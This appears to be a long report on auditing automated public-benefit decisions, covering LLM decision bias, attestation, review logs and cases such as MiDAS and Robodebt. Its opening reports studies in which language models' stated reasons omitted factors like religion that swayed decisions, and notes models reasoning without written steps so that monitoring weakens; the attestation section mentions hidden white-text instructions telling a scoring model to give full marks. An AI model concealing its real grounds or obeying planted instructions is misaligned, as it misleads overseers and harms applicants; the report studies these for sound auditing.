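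Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, studied tasks closer to an official's work. They had seven models decide on job applicants, loans and university admissions, using pairs of applications that differed in one attribute, and counted the pairs in which the decision flipped. Random variation should flip decisions about equally often in both directions, so they looked for an imbalance. They reported an attribute as a hidden influence if the imbalance was statistically significant and the model cited the attribute in at most 30% of the flipped pairs.

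Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often when a sentence in the application gave the applicant a minority religion. It cited religion in 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped. For one application in a pair, it described the applicant's debt as too serious to overlook, but for the other it described the same debt as outweighed by good credit. In the hiring task, several models favoured women or applicants with Black-sounding names by roughly 3 to 5 percentage points without mentioning this in their reasons. Nobody could detect effects this small from a single file, where each set of reasons looks sensible.

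A model's written reasoning deserves more trust when the task is hard. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that the reasoning tends to be faithful if the model needs it to reach the answer, although models can also keep writing long after their answer is fixed. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) likewise finds that task difficulty affects whether the text plays a causal role.

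Models need to write down less and less of their reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested how hard a mathematics problem models could solve without any written steps. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems in this test that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, whereas earlier models had managed problems of about six minutes at most. The trend will probably continue, because OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that the ability to solve problems without written steps improves as models get better at predicting text in their first stage of training.

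Casework differs greatly from competition mathematics, but judging whether a few letters and a flight record point to emigration probably takes much less than 40 minutes of thought. A current model may well have reached its conclusion before it writes any text.

An office can test a model's stated reason by changing the factor cited as decisive and checking whether the output changes as the reasoning implies, as *Position* (2026) describes. If the stated reason is a missing return flight, the auditor adds a return flight and runs the model another 20 times. A fall in the average score from 0.70 to 0.20 would support the stated reason. If the average stays near 0.70, the score depended on something else. The test covers only the factor that the auditor changes, so other influences may remain hidden.

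The office should keep the text anyway, because it records what the model produced and what the clerk had on the screen. It can also expose mistakes, such as a misread date. Somebody should investigate if the text mentions the claimant's nationality, but the lack of a mention is no evidence that nationality played no part. In the ten-question record, the text belongs with what the program asserted. It can't replace the clerk's explanation of which rule applied and why.

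### Proving which program ran

Sometimes the office or its supplier refuses to let outsiders run the model. Remote attestation can then prove which program ran without revealing it. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes it for public agencies that use a language model to help score grant applications. These agencies want to hide the model and the scoring guide so that applicants can't tailor their applications to them, but applicants want to know that the agency used the model and guide it had approved.

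The proposal relies on hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a file, and even a small change to the file produces a different hash.

1. The agency publishes the hashes of the approved model, scoring guide, prompt template and software, in a log that it can't quietly rewrite later.
2. The model runs in a sealed-off part of a processor, which even the company operating the computer can't look into or alter. When it starts, the processor takes a fingerprint of everything loaded there and signs it with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer.
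3. Software takes hashes of the application as submitted, of a cleaned version, of the complete text that goes into the model, and of the output. The cleaning removes hidden instructions, such as white text on a white page that tells the model to give full marks, and the software lists anything suspicious it found.
4. The sealed part signs all of this together with the time, before the output leaves it.
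5. An auditor compares the signed hashes with the published ones and with the application on file.

If everything matches, the auditor knows that the approved model and scoring guide processed this application and that nobody changed the output afterwards. Bicakci claims no more than that. The model may still be biased or badly calibrated, and the scoring guide may reward the wrong things. The proof also depends on the chip manufacturer's keys being secure and on the cleaning step catching every trick. An agency that maintains its own list of approved hashes has a conflict of interest, so Bicakci would prefer an independent body to maintain it. People make the final funding decision, which the agency records separately.

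A zero-knowledge proof, a stricter method, would show mathematically that the computation was correct without revealing the model, but Bicakci considers it still too slow for large language models. The attestation design comes without measurements of speed or cost. The inputs must also still be stored, because the signed bundle contains only their hashes and an auditor can't rerun a model on hashes.

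Attestation could have shown the Houston teachers that SAS ran the same approved program for everyone, without SAS revealing its code. But the judge defined an accurate score as one calculated from the right data by properly tested software. A hash doesn't show whether a program has bugs, and the processor would sign a score even if somebody had loaded the wrong students' results. The teachers would still have needed an expert with access to the code and the data to redo the calculation.

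## Recording what the human reviewer did

Replay and attestation test only the program, not the clerk who suspended the woman's allowance about a minute after opening her file. Her rights can depend on whether the clerk's review counts as a human decision, because many legal protections apply only when a machine decides alone. An agency can avoid those protections by saying that a person signed off on every case, so the office needs a record of what that person did.

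### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if a contract requires the decision, the person has explicitly agreed to it, or a law authorises it with suitable safeguards. A benefits office would normally need such a law to make these decisions without human involvement.

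The leading case is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called SCHUFA, from the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU). SCHUFA is a German company that scores how likely people are to repay loans. A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret, and said its customers made the actual decisions.

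The court held that if a lender "draws strongly" on a score, producing the score is itself a decision under Article 22. Otherwise the applicant could not get the explanation the GDPR promises, because SCHUFA would not be treated as having made a decision and the lender would not know how SCHUFA had reached the score. The court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody complains.

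Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the outcome depended on the lender's behaviour. The German court had found that a low score led to a refusal "in almost all cases". The CJEU didn't set a percentage, and its reasoning concerned a score that one organisation passes to another. It is less certain how the ruling applies to an office that both calculates the score and acts on it, although the same risk of evasion exists there. If the office's clerks suspended 98 of every 100 people flagged, a claimant could argue that the score had determined the outcome. The office could reply that the clerks had examined each case and found most of the flags correct, but it would need records to prove it.

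Federal rules for American unemployment insurance require merit staff (civil servants hired on merit) to establish the facts and determine eligibility. *Evaluation as Due Process* (Ho, Martin and colleagues, 2025) argues that federal policy also pushes states to outsource their technology, which leaves them unsure how much they may automate. The paper recommends that agencies measure whether people or machines are more likely to take benefits away wrongly, which Michigan had not done when it automated the whole process.

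### How MiDAS found fraud

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. In *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan called it "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". MiDAS followed logic trees, or chains of if-then rules, that the agency had supplied.

1. MiDAS compared the wages employers reported with what claimants had told the agency. If the two didn't match, it sent the claimant a questionnaire.
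2. Claimants had 10 days to reply online or 14 days by post. If they missed the deadline, the rules produced a finding that they had intentionally misled the agency.
3. Some multiple-choice answers led to the same finding, even if the claimant also indicated that any false information was unintentional. MiDAS had no means of judging intent.
4. MiDAS sent notices demanding the money back, plus a penalty of two to four times the amount. Claimants had 30 days to appeal.
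5. If they neither appealed nor paid, MiDAS had their tax refunds intercepted, and the agency could then take money from their wages.

The agency also averaged wages over the quarter when it had no weekly figures. Someone who worked in April and claimed benefits in June could therefore appear to have been working while claiming. One notice stated that Khadija Cole had earned $733.45 every week from 5 April to 28 June 2014.

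Some claimants say they never saw the questionnaire, which the agency had sent to an old address or posted to an online account they no longer checked. Patti Jo Cahoo stopped collecting benefits in 2013. The agency posted a questionnaire to her account in May 2014. Because she did not reply, it found a year later that she had committed fraud. It demanded $7,095 and a penalty of $28,380.

### What a name in the log proves

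For each stage of a case, MiDAS logged the name of the employee who had moved the case forward, or the word "batch" if the software had done so. In Kristen Mendyk's case, the agency's witness reviewed the file and testified that an examiner had made the fraud findings. But the log had "batch" next to every step from adjudication to closure. The steps took seconds and happened between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m.

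Michelle Davison's log had an employee's name next to every entry but one. The names didn't show that anyone had exercised judgement, because staff used the same logic trees as the software, and those trees required a fraud finding whenever a claimant failed to reply. The judge therefore saw little difference between decisions made by staff and those made by the software. A useful log has to show what the employee was free to decide, as well as the employee's name.

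The consulting firm CSG had advised the agency to let MiDAS only recommend decisions, which an examiner would then review. Under its proposal, examiners would need a manager's approval to disagree with MiDAS but not to agree with it. CSG had also urged the agency to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud. Even if the agency had adopted the review step, examiners would have found it easier to agree with MiDAS than to disagree.

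In August 2015 the agency turned off automatic fraud decisions after staff warned that the system found fraud too often. The next month the US Department of Labor told the agency in writing that an automated system may not make such determinations. The agency's director replied that staff had found no such limit in the rules, according to a 2021 opinion in the same case by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan. In November the department formally found that the practice had violated federal regulations.

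### What the 93% measured

The agency then reviewed its old fraud findings. FOX 17's *State overturns thousands of unemployment fraud cases, repays millions* (2016) reported that by December 2016 it had checked 22,427 cases and overturned 93% of them. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017) gives the number overturned as 20,965. The 93% is correct for the cases checked by then, but people often apply it to everyone the system accused. Ho and colleagues, for example, write that the system accused nearly 40,000 applicants with an error rate of 93%. The 40,000 figure seems to come from the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), which used it for everyone whose case was under review.

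*Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Talent Investment Agency, 2017) reports the final results, and *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (WKAR, 2017) gives the overall reversal rate.

| Cases reviewed | Number | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| First batch, by December 2016 | 22,427 | 93% |
| All cases the computer had resolved | 40,195 | 85% |
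| Cases the computer had referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| Both groups together, August 2017 | 62,784 | 70% |

A reversal meant that the finding of fraud had been wrong, but the claimant might still owe money. The agency said that in most of the reversed cases, people had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. It was refunding $20.8 million.

In the table, the error rate for cases that reached an investigator is about half that of the other group, but those cases may have had stronger evidence to begin with. A reversal rate of 44% is also terrible for accusations of fraud. By May 2017 the agency had reviewed 14,454 cases with "some level of staff involvement" and reversed 6,872. In 72% of those reversals, the original finding had relied on averaged quarterly wages, and having a person apply the averaging rule didn't make it more accurate.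 In another 15%, the agency reversed the finding after reaching the claimant and getting new information, which an investigator could perhaps have gotten the first time.

### The lawsuits and the settlement

The state agreed to suspend collections and review the findings as part of a settlement in federal court. Grant Bauserman and others sued for damages in state court. The agency had demanded $19,910 from Bauserman, who protested in time and sent in information. It intercepted his tax refund in June 2015 before reviewing what he had sent. Three months later it declared its findings void and returned the money.

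In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court held that people can claim damages from the state for such a violation of the state constitution if they have no other adequate remedy. In October 2022, the state agreed to pay $20 million, and a judge gave final approval in January 2024, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). The settlement covered about 3,000 people, according to Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (2024). This is far fewer than the roughly 44,000 reversed cases because, as Michigan Public (2023) reported, the settlement covered only people who had made payments or lost tax refunds without a chance to be heard.

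Cahoo and her fellow plaintiffs did worse in their federal suit against two of the agency's supervisors. In 2023, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit held in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* that the supervisors were immune because no earlier case had clearly established that procedures like the agency's were unlawful. The agency had sent the plaintiffs notices months or years before it took any money. The court did not decide whether the forms violated the Constitution, and automatic decision-making was no longer part of the appeal.

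### Do officials follow the advice?

*Rethinking the Loop* (Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban, 2025) warns of automation bias, or relying too much on an algorithm's advice even when other evidence points against it. It takes the definition from *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022), which tested for the bias in the Netherlands. Participants made decisions about teachers' employment. Some received a prediction from an algorithm and others the same prediction from a human expert.

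In the first experiment, with 605 participants, people followed the algorithm no more than they followed the expert. The second, with 904, found the same, but people followed advice from either source more readily when it fitted a stereotype about the teacher's group. The third, with 1,345 civil servants, found neither a preference for the algorithm's advice nor an effect of stereotypes. It took place shortly after a Dutch scandal over discrimination in childcare benefits, which Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think had made the civil servants more careful. The experiments compare two sources of advice, so they can't rule out that people trusted both too much.

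In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova studied real decisions at an American child-abuse hotline, where staff used a risk score to help decide which calls to investigate. A technical fault had caused the tool to display some wrong scores, so the researchers could compare how staff treated wrong and correct ones. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. The errors were not randomly assigned, but the result suggests that reviewers can catch mistakes if they have other information about the case. MiDAS's logic trees gave staff no reason to look for such information.

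An office can't know whether its clerks follow the score blindly unless it checks. It should break down how often they agree with the score by claimant group, because an overall average would hide clerks who disagree with the score only when they find the claimant sympathetic.

### What to log

Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban argue that reviewers need time, relevant information and the power to overturn a result, though they acknowledge that research has not settled which form of oversight works best for benefits. A log can at least record evidence of each of these three conditions. The entries below are for the woman's case.

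| What to log | Entry for 9 June | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| What the clerk saw, in order | Score, flight record, wage register | A page can be open without anyone reading it. |
| Time spent | 58 seconds | A clerk can leave the file open over lunch. |
| Further evidence sought | Wage register searched, claimant not contacted | Clerks may run a search only to have it in the log. |
| Reason for agreeing or overriding | "No local wages since March" | Clerks can paste the same sentence into every case. |
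| Authority to override | Clerk may clear a flag without approval | A manager may discourage clerks from using the power. |

A clerk who sees the score first may read everything else as confirmation of it. In *Bias in the Loop*, Ugale (2026) warns that fraud examiners can rely too heavily on a risk score or look for familiar patterns. The office could hide the score until the clerk has entered a provisional view. The record would then show whether the score changed the clerk's mind, although a clerk in a hurry could enter "unsure" every time.

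Many systems require a reason only when the reviewer overrides the result, which makes agreeing quicker. The office should require reasons of similar length for agreeing and overriding. It should also log how often managers reverse a reviewer's overrides, since a reviewer whose overrides are always reversed has little real authority. Staff who resent the monitoring may fill in the log less honestly.

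### Why the override rate is not enough

The simplest statistic is the share of flags that clerks override, but it is hard to interpret unless the office knows how many flags were wrong. At the invented office's threshold of 70, the program flags 1,750 people, including 1,000 residents flagged by mistake. An override rate of 2% would mean that clerks clear at most 35 of those residents. If only 2% of the flags were wrong, the same rate could mean that clerks caught every mistake.

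Even an override rate that matches the share of wrong flags is weak evidence that clerks reviewed the cases well. Suppose 1,000 of 1,750 flags wrongly mark residents as emigrants, and clerks clear 1,000 flags at random. They would clear about 571 residents and 429 emigrants, and leave 429 residents suspended. A manager who sets a target for overrides could easily get this result.

### Checking whether there was time

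Suppose a clerk reviews 200 cases in a 7.5-hour working day. That allows 135 seconds for each case if the clerk takes no breaks. If 20 of the cases each need a ten-minute phone call, the calls take 3 hours and 20 minutes, which leaves about 83 seconds for each of the other 180 cases.

An auditor can estimate how long a clerk had for each case from the number of cases and the staff rota, without trusting the timer in the case system. If the manual requires checks that take five minutes and the clerk had less time than that per case, the clerk cannot have done them all for every case. Having enough time doesn't prove that the clerk did the checks, since a clerk with ten minutes per case may spend nine of them on something else. A short review can also be a good one, for example when the claimant's file contains last week's payslip. The auditor should therefore look at how review times vary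 between cases. A clerk who spends between 40 and 45 seconds on every case is probably not adjusting the review to the evidence.

Managers can make the average look better by adding easy cases to the queue or counting training hours as review time. If they set a minimum time instead, clerks may simply wait before clicking.

### Planting known errors in the queue

The office can test reviewers more directly by adding cases whose correct answers it already knows. Airport security similarly inserts images of fake weapons into X-rays of luggage. The benefits office could reuse old cases in which an appeal showed that the flag was wrong, changing the names and dates. It also needs cases in which the flag was right, because a clerk who clears everybody would otherwise score perfectly. The software must prevent decisions on these test cases from affecting real people.

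Suppose three clerks each receive 40 wrong flags and 40 correct ones over a month, mixed in with about 4,000 real cases.

| Clerk | Wrong flags cleared | Correct flags cleared |
|---|---|---|
| A | 28 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| B | 38 of 40 | 36 of 40 |
| C | 2 of 40 | 0 of 40 |

Clerk B catches the most errors but clears almost everybody, and clerk C approves almost every flag. Only clerk A can tell correct flags from wrong ones. With just 40 wrong flags in the test, clerk A's true catch rate could plausibly be from 55% to 82%, so the test is better for measuring a whole team than for detecting small differences between clerks. If the whole team caught 70% of real errors, it would still suspend 300 of the 1,000 wrongly flagged residents.

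Tests with planted cases can overstate how well reviewers do. Clerks may recognise the cases and warn each other, and errors found on appeal may be easier to spot than those nobody found. Adding errors can also change how people search. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner found that volunteers searching images for target objects missed 7% of them when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. An office whose program is rarely wrong should therefore plant few errors at a time and run the test for longer. It can also have a second clerk review a random sample of real cases without seeing the first clerk's decision.

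For each planted case, the office should record whether the clerk could have found the error, and where. If the evidence was a payslip on the screen, a miss suggests that the clerk was careless or rushed. In the woman's case, the system had hidden her email and the office had no ferry data, so even a clerk with an hour could have found the error only by contacting her.

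## Giving reasons and a way to appeal

The woman could have cleared up the mistake in one phone call if the office had told her what it believed. Countries have different laws on what an office must tell people before it acts. In the United States, much of this law goes back to a welfare case from 1970.

### What due process requires

The US Constitution forbids states to take someone's property without "due process of law", and the Supreme Court applied this to welfare payments in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970). New York City gave recipients at least seven days' notice, with reasons, before it stopped their payments. They could reply in writing but could not appear before the official who decided.

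The court held that this was not enough, because many recipients could not write well enough to make their case and needed the money to live on while they waited. The city had to let them speak to the official and question the witnesses against them. The official had to state, at least briefly, the reasons and evidence for the decision, and could not be someone who had taken part in the decision under review. Justice Black objected in dissent that the government would go on paying people it owed nothing and could never recover the money. The majority accepted that cost and thought prompt hearings would reduce it.

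Six years later the court refused to require such a hearing for disability benefits. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) weighs three factors:

1. what the person stands to lose;
2. how likely the current procedure is to produce a wrong decision, and how much an extra safeguard would help;
3. the government's interest, including the cost of the safeguard.

Eldridge lost because disability benefits did not depend on financial need and the decisions rested mostly on doctors' reports, which a claimant could answer in writing. But the procedure the court approved still gave claimants the agency's reasons, access to its evidence and a chance to reply, all before payments stopped.

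The invented benefits office would do badly on this test. The woman could lose her rent money. At the threshold of 70, 1,000 of the 1,750 flags are wrong, and many of those residents could correct the mistake by replying to a letter. If the allowance is 200 a month, waiting a month for replies means paying 150,000 to the 750 people who have left, while suspending everyone flagged immediately withholds 200,000 from residents. At a threshold of 90, the office would overpay 80,000 by waiting or withhold 20,000 by suspending. That gives it a better argument, although a missed rent payment can do more harm than an overpayment of the same size. In either case, the office needs its error counts to show a judge that the risk of a wrong decision is low.

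### Formulas that cut care

In July 2011, Idaho sent notices cutting the care budgets of adults with developmental disabilities who lived at home. Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, paid for their care. *K.W. v. Armstrong*, a page by the ACLU of Idaho, which represented the adults, reports that the state at first refused to disclose its budget formula, saying it was a trade secret.

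The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016) describes how an assessor ticked boxes about a person's needs, such as help with feeding, and software used a formula to convert the answers into a dollar amount. For one woman, the formula started at $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 for her age and added $8,881.87 for her living situation, among other adjustments.

Anybody could follow this arithmetic once they had it, but the state had little reason to trust the amounts. It could use only 733 of its 3,512 past records to build the formula. One of the faulty records gave a budget of $24 million. The state knew it should recalibrate the formula every year and didn't. It estimated that 10% to 15% of participants got too little, but never checked. When staff still reconsidered budgets by hand, they raised 62% of the ones they reconsidered. That should have prompted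 an investigation, although 62% isn't the formula's error rate, since people who ask for reconsideration probably have stronger cases than average.

The appeal process could not make up for these errors. A manager could raise a budget only if "health and safety" required it, but no rule defined that phrase, and the state did not tell people why the manager had refused. The judge held that the state must give reasons for each refusal, and ordered it to plan how it would define the phrase, test the formula, and find a competent helper for everyone who appealed.

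The state's third draft of its budget notice failed too. It had one box for changes that the assessor had "observed or verified". If the assessor relied on someone else's comments, the participant would not learn who had made them or what they said. The judge suggested a separate box for verified changes, with a line for how the assessor had verified them. For example, "your day-centre worker told us on 4 May that you dress yourself" is much easier for a participant to answer than "we verified that you now dress yourself".

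The participants won almost everything but still lack a working system. The court appointed a special master in 2024 to speed things up, but in November 2025, nine years after the settlement, the ACLU of Idaho wrote that the state had yet to introduce a fair system.

In January 2016, Arkansas began using an algorithm instead of nurses' judgement to set hours of home care, and almost half the recipients lost services, according to *Elder v. Gillespie* (U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit, 2022). Recipients who sued in state court said their hours had fallen by 43% on average, according to Justia's summary of *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*. Legal Aid of Arkansas, which represented them, reports in *ARChoices* that the director in charge and senior staff testified that they did not understand the algorithm.

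That November, a federal judge ordered the state to explain each cut in plain terms, with specific references to the method and as much detail as practicable about the person's health. Officials who don't understand an algorithm can hardly write such an explanation. In May 2018, a state judge barred the algorithm because the department had adopted it without adequate public notice. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS to appeal ban on formula; algorithm pared home-based care* (2018) reported that the department had an emergency rule approved the same week. The judge held the department in contempt, but a higher court overturned that order, according to a later Democrat-Gazette report.

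Medicaid rules require ten days' notice of a cut, and the state must continue the services if the person appeals in time. After Arkansas switched to another assessment tool in 2019, three people asked to keep their care during their appeals and still lost it for two to three months. The state called this a mistake. The three alleged that the state's computers were programmed to make each cut by the tenth day after the notice. If so, people could keep their care during an appeal only if someone entered the appeal in the system before then.

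A notice can be inadequate even when the calculation behind it is simple. Florida ended people's Medicaid because their income was too high. The Florida Health Justice Project's *FHJP Court Victory* (2026), by lawyers for the recipients, reports that the state said its notices did not need individual facts because the public is presumed to know the law and people could phone for details. The judge called the notices "incorrect, confusing, misleading" and ordered the state to include the household size and income it had used, according to the Tampa Bay Times' *Florida failed to give due process to thousands kicked off Medicaid* (2026). An appeals court upheld the ruling in November 2026, as the National Health Law Program's *Chianne D. et al v. Jason Weida, Middle District of Florida* reports. The recipients' lawyers had argued that the state's computer system already stored such facts and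 added them to other letters (National Health Law Program (2024)).

### Checking a match before acting on it

In the United States, the Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988 applies when an agency compares databases and finds something that counts against a person receiving federal benefits. The agency may not cut the person's payments until it has independently verified the information, sent a notice of its findings, and given the person time to contest them. The person has 30 days unless the programme sets its own period. If the match concerns income, the agency must confirm the amount, whether the person actually had the use of it, and when.

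The Act has several exceptions. An agency's data integrity board can waive the verification, though not the notice, for reliable data that show only who received a federal benefit and how much. An agency does not have to wait for a reply if public health or safety is at risk. The Act does not cover some tax matches, or matches that law enforcement agencies make while investigating named people. In 2016 Congress exempted inspectors general, the officials who look for fraud and waste inside agencies. A score that a model calculates from an agency's own database probably isn't a "match", even though it may be less reliable than one.

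### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019, Australia ran a scheme, known as Robodebt, that reversed this order. It used tax data to identify people who had supposedly been overpaid benefits, and they then had to disprove the result.

The amount of a benefit depended on the person's earnings in each fortnight, but the tax office supplied annual totals. The scheme divided the annual total by the number of fortnights and treated the average as the person's actual earnings in each one. Michigan's MiDAS made the same mistake with quarterly wages.

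Suppose a man earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, or A$26,000 in total, then loses his job and correctly reports no income for 13 fortnights. His income averages A$1,000 a fortnight over the 26 fortnights. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$100, the program calculates that he was overpaid A$450 in each of the 13 fortnights and bills him for A$5,850, though he owes nothing.

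The department wrote to people about the discrepancy between the two sets of figures. Those who did not reply, or could not find payslips that were often years old, got a debt based on the average. The department had the power to ask employers for the payslips and had routinely used it before, but the scheme's savings depended on not using it.

In November 2019, the Federal Court declared one such debt, Deanna Amato's, invalid. The government agreed to the order, which stated that the decision-maker had no material that could show she owed anything. A judge later said the government had wrongly claimed about A$1.76 billion from 433,000 people, about 381,000 of whom had paid a total of A$751 million.

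In its July 2023 report, a Royal Commission, a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after receiving debts. It also found that government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging did not fit the law, yet the proposal that went to Cabinet the next year did not mention averaging and said no new legislation was necessary.

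At each stage, somebody lacked a record that could have exposed the problem.

| Stage | Missing record | What it would have revealed |
|---|---|---|
| Cabinet approval | The legal advice, attached to the proposal | The government's own lawyers thought the method unlawful. |
| Calculation | Pay for each fortnight | Many people had reported their income correctly. |
| First letter | A plain statement that the department would average the annual figure | Recipients had to show when they earned the money, not only how much. |
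| Appeals | A list of tribunal rulings on averaging, sent to whoever ran the scheme | Tribunal members had repeatedly rejected the method. |

The first and last of these documents existed, but the people who needed them did not have them. The tribunal did not publish its rulings at that level, and the department did not appeal against the rulings but kept averaging.

Better logs could have helped people to stop the scheme sooner, but they would not have made the debts lawful. If the department had recorded every tax file, division and letter perfectly, auditors could have recalculated each debt to the cent, and they would have found that the department had no evidence of what anyone earned in any particular fortnight.

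The government refunded the money and agreed in 2020 to pay A$112 million to settle a class action. The commission's findings led to an appeal against that settlement, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision-making* (2025) now tells agencies to identify their legal authority both for a decision and for automating it, and to have a way to find and fix errors on a large scale. The guide's first edition came out in 2007, eight years before Robodebt, but publishing it was not enough to prevent the scheme's failures.

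### Reasons that arrive too late

American courts generally don't let an agency that loses confidence in its original reason for a decision substitute a better one. In *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1943), the Supreme Court held that a court may uphold an agency's order only on the grounds the agency relied on when it made the order.

The court applied this rule in *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020). In 2017 the department had issued a memo ending DACA, a programme that protected from deportation about 700,000 people who came to the country as children, because it said the programme was illegal. A lower court found this explanation inadequate, and a new secretary wrote a second memo with further reasons nine months after the first. The Supreme Court refused to consider the new reasons. The department could either explain its original reasoning more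 fully or make a new decision for new reasons, following the procedure for a new decision.

In the woman's case, the office suspends her allowance because it has no record of a return flight, and she produces her ferry ticket. The office then tells the court that her child isn't on any local school register. If the *Chenery* rule applied, this new reason could not justify the suspension of 9 June. The office would have to restore the allowance and, if it still had doubts, send a new notice that she could answer. Without the rule, she would have to prepare to answer one reason and then face a different one at the hearing.

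This rule gives the decision record much of its legal value, because the record fixes the reasons on the day of the decision. It also prevents an agency from defending what a clerk did in June with a convincing justification that a language model wrote in September. The rule binds courts that review US federal agencies, but a tribunal that decides the whole case afresh can often consider new evidence from both sides.

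### Rights to an explanation in Europe

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on how much a company must explain about an automated decision. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a contract worth about €10 a month because an automated credit check found that she might not be able to pay. The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The court held that the company had to explain which of her data it had used and how, in a form she could understand. Giving her a complex formula or a description of every step would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might be.

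The company had also claimed trade secrets. The court held that the company must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, and that the authority or court, not the company, weighs the secret against the person's right.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers decisions that rely on listed high-risk systems and seriously affect the person, even if an official makes the final choice. Like the Act's other rules for listed uses, it probably won't help many people before December 2027.

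French law requires a public body that bases a decision about a person on an algorithm, even partly, to say so in the decision. On request, the body must also disclose how much the algorithm contributed, what data it processed and where the data came from, the parameters and their weights as applied to that person, and the operations the algorithm carried out. Since July 2020, a fully automated decision without the required statement has been void. France's Constitutional Council ruled in 2018 that a public body may not rely solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the body's control.

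If 60 of the woman's 83 points came from the missing return flight and 23 from the lack of local wages, the three rules would produce different answers.

| Rule | What she could learn | When it would not help |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, after *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* | With a recorded return, her score would have been 23, and the program would not have flagged her. | A clerk really made the decision, so it was not solely automated. |
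| AI Act, Article 86 | The program flagged her for a missing return flight, and a clerk checked her wages and suspended her. | The program follows handwritten rules and does not count as AI. |
| French law | The flight counted for 60 points and the wages for 23, and the flight data came from the border agency. | Disclosure would reveal a protected secret, for example about public security. |

The French answer is the most complete, but the first one would probably help her most, because it tells her what to send. With all three, she has to ask for the details, and she may not think to do that while her rent is overdue.

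### What visa applicants work out for themselves

Canada's immigration department sorts visitor visa applications with a model based on decision trees, which it chose over more complex models partly because it can explain them well. It published an impact assessment and a peer review. The model can approve an applicant's eligibility, but only officers can refuse an application, and they do not see the model's rules or its analysis of the case.

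In *Is This Not Enough?*, Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) compared these documents with 3,227 posts from five Reddit forums on Canadian immigration. Software sorted the posts into 42 groups, and the researchers closely read the three specifically about visitor visas, which contained about 5% of the posts.

The applicants discussed refusals and waiting times, not decision trees. One described a friend whom Canada had refused a transit visa because his finances were "insufficient to support the stated purpose of travel". He had reported C$1,500 for a layover of about four hours, and the poster asked whether that wasn't enough. The letter quoted in the post included no figure, so others compared bank balances and guessed. Some asked whether a US visa or a particular nationality would help. Others used strangers' waiting times to predict their own, because the official estimate had risen to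 around 400 days. In its assessment, the department rated the effect on people's rights as "little to no impact", but one woman was trying to get her parents into the country before she gave birth.

The posts can't show how common such problems are, since people whose applications go smoothly have less reason to write. They also can't show that the model caused any refusal or delay. But they support the narrower conclusion that publishing how a model works does little to help applicants whose refusal letters don't explain what was wrong with their own case. Because officers never see the triage analysis, they could not explain its role in a letter.

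### Rewriting a notice

The invented office's letter might originally have read like this:

> Your child allowance has been suspended from 9 June because you no longer meet the residence condition (code R7). You may have a right of appeal. Further information is available on our website.

A usable letter would go out on 9 June as a warning, before any money stops:

> We may stop your child allowance on 9 July. Please contact us before then. You can claim the allowance only while you live in this country. Airline records show that you flew abroad on 3 March, and we have no record of a flight back. A computer program flagged this. A member of staff then looked for wages paid to you here since March and found none. We may be wrong, because we do not receive records of journeys by ferry, train or car. If you live here, phone the residence team on the number above, or send us one document dated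 after your return. A ferry ticket, a payslip or a letter from a doctor or school would do. If you have none of these, phone us and we will find another way to check. You can also appeal to the tribunal, by phone or in writing, until 9 August. If you appeal before 9 July, we will keep paying you until the tribunal decides.

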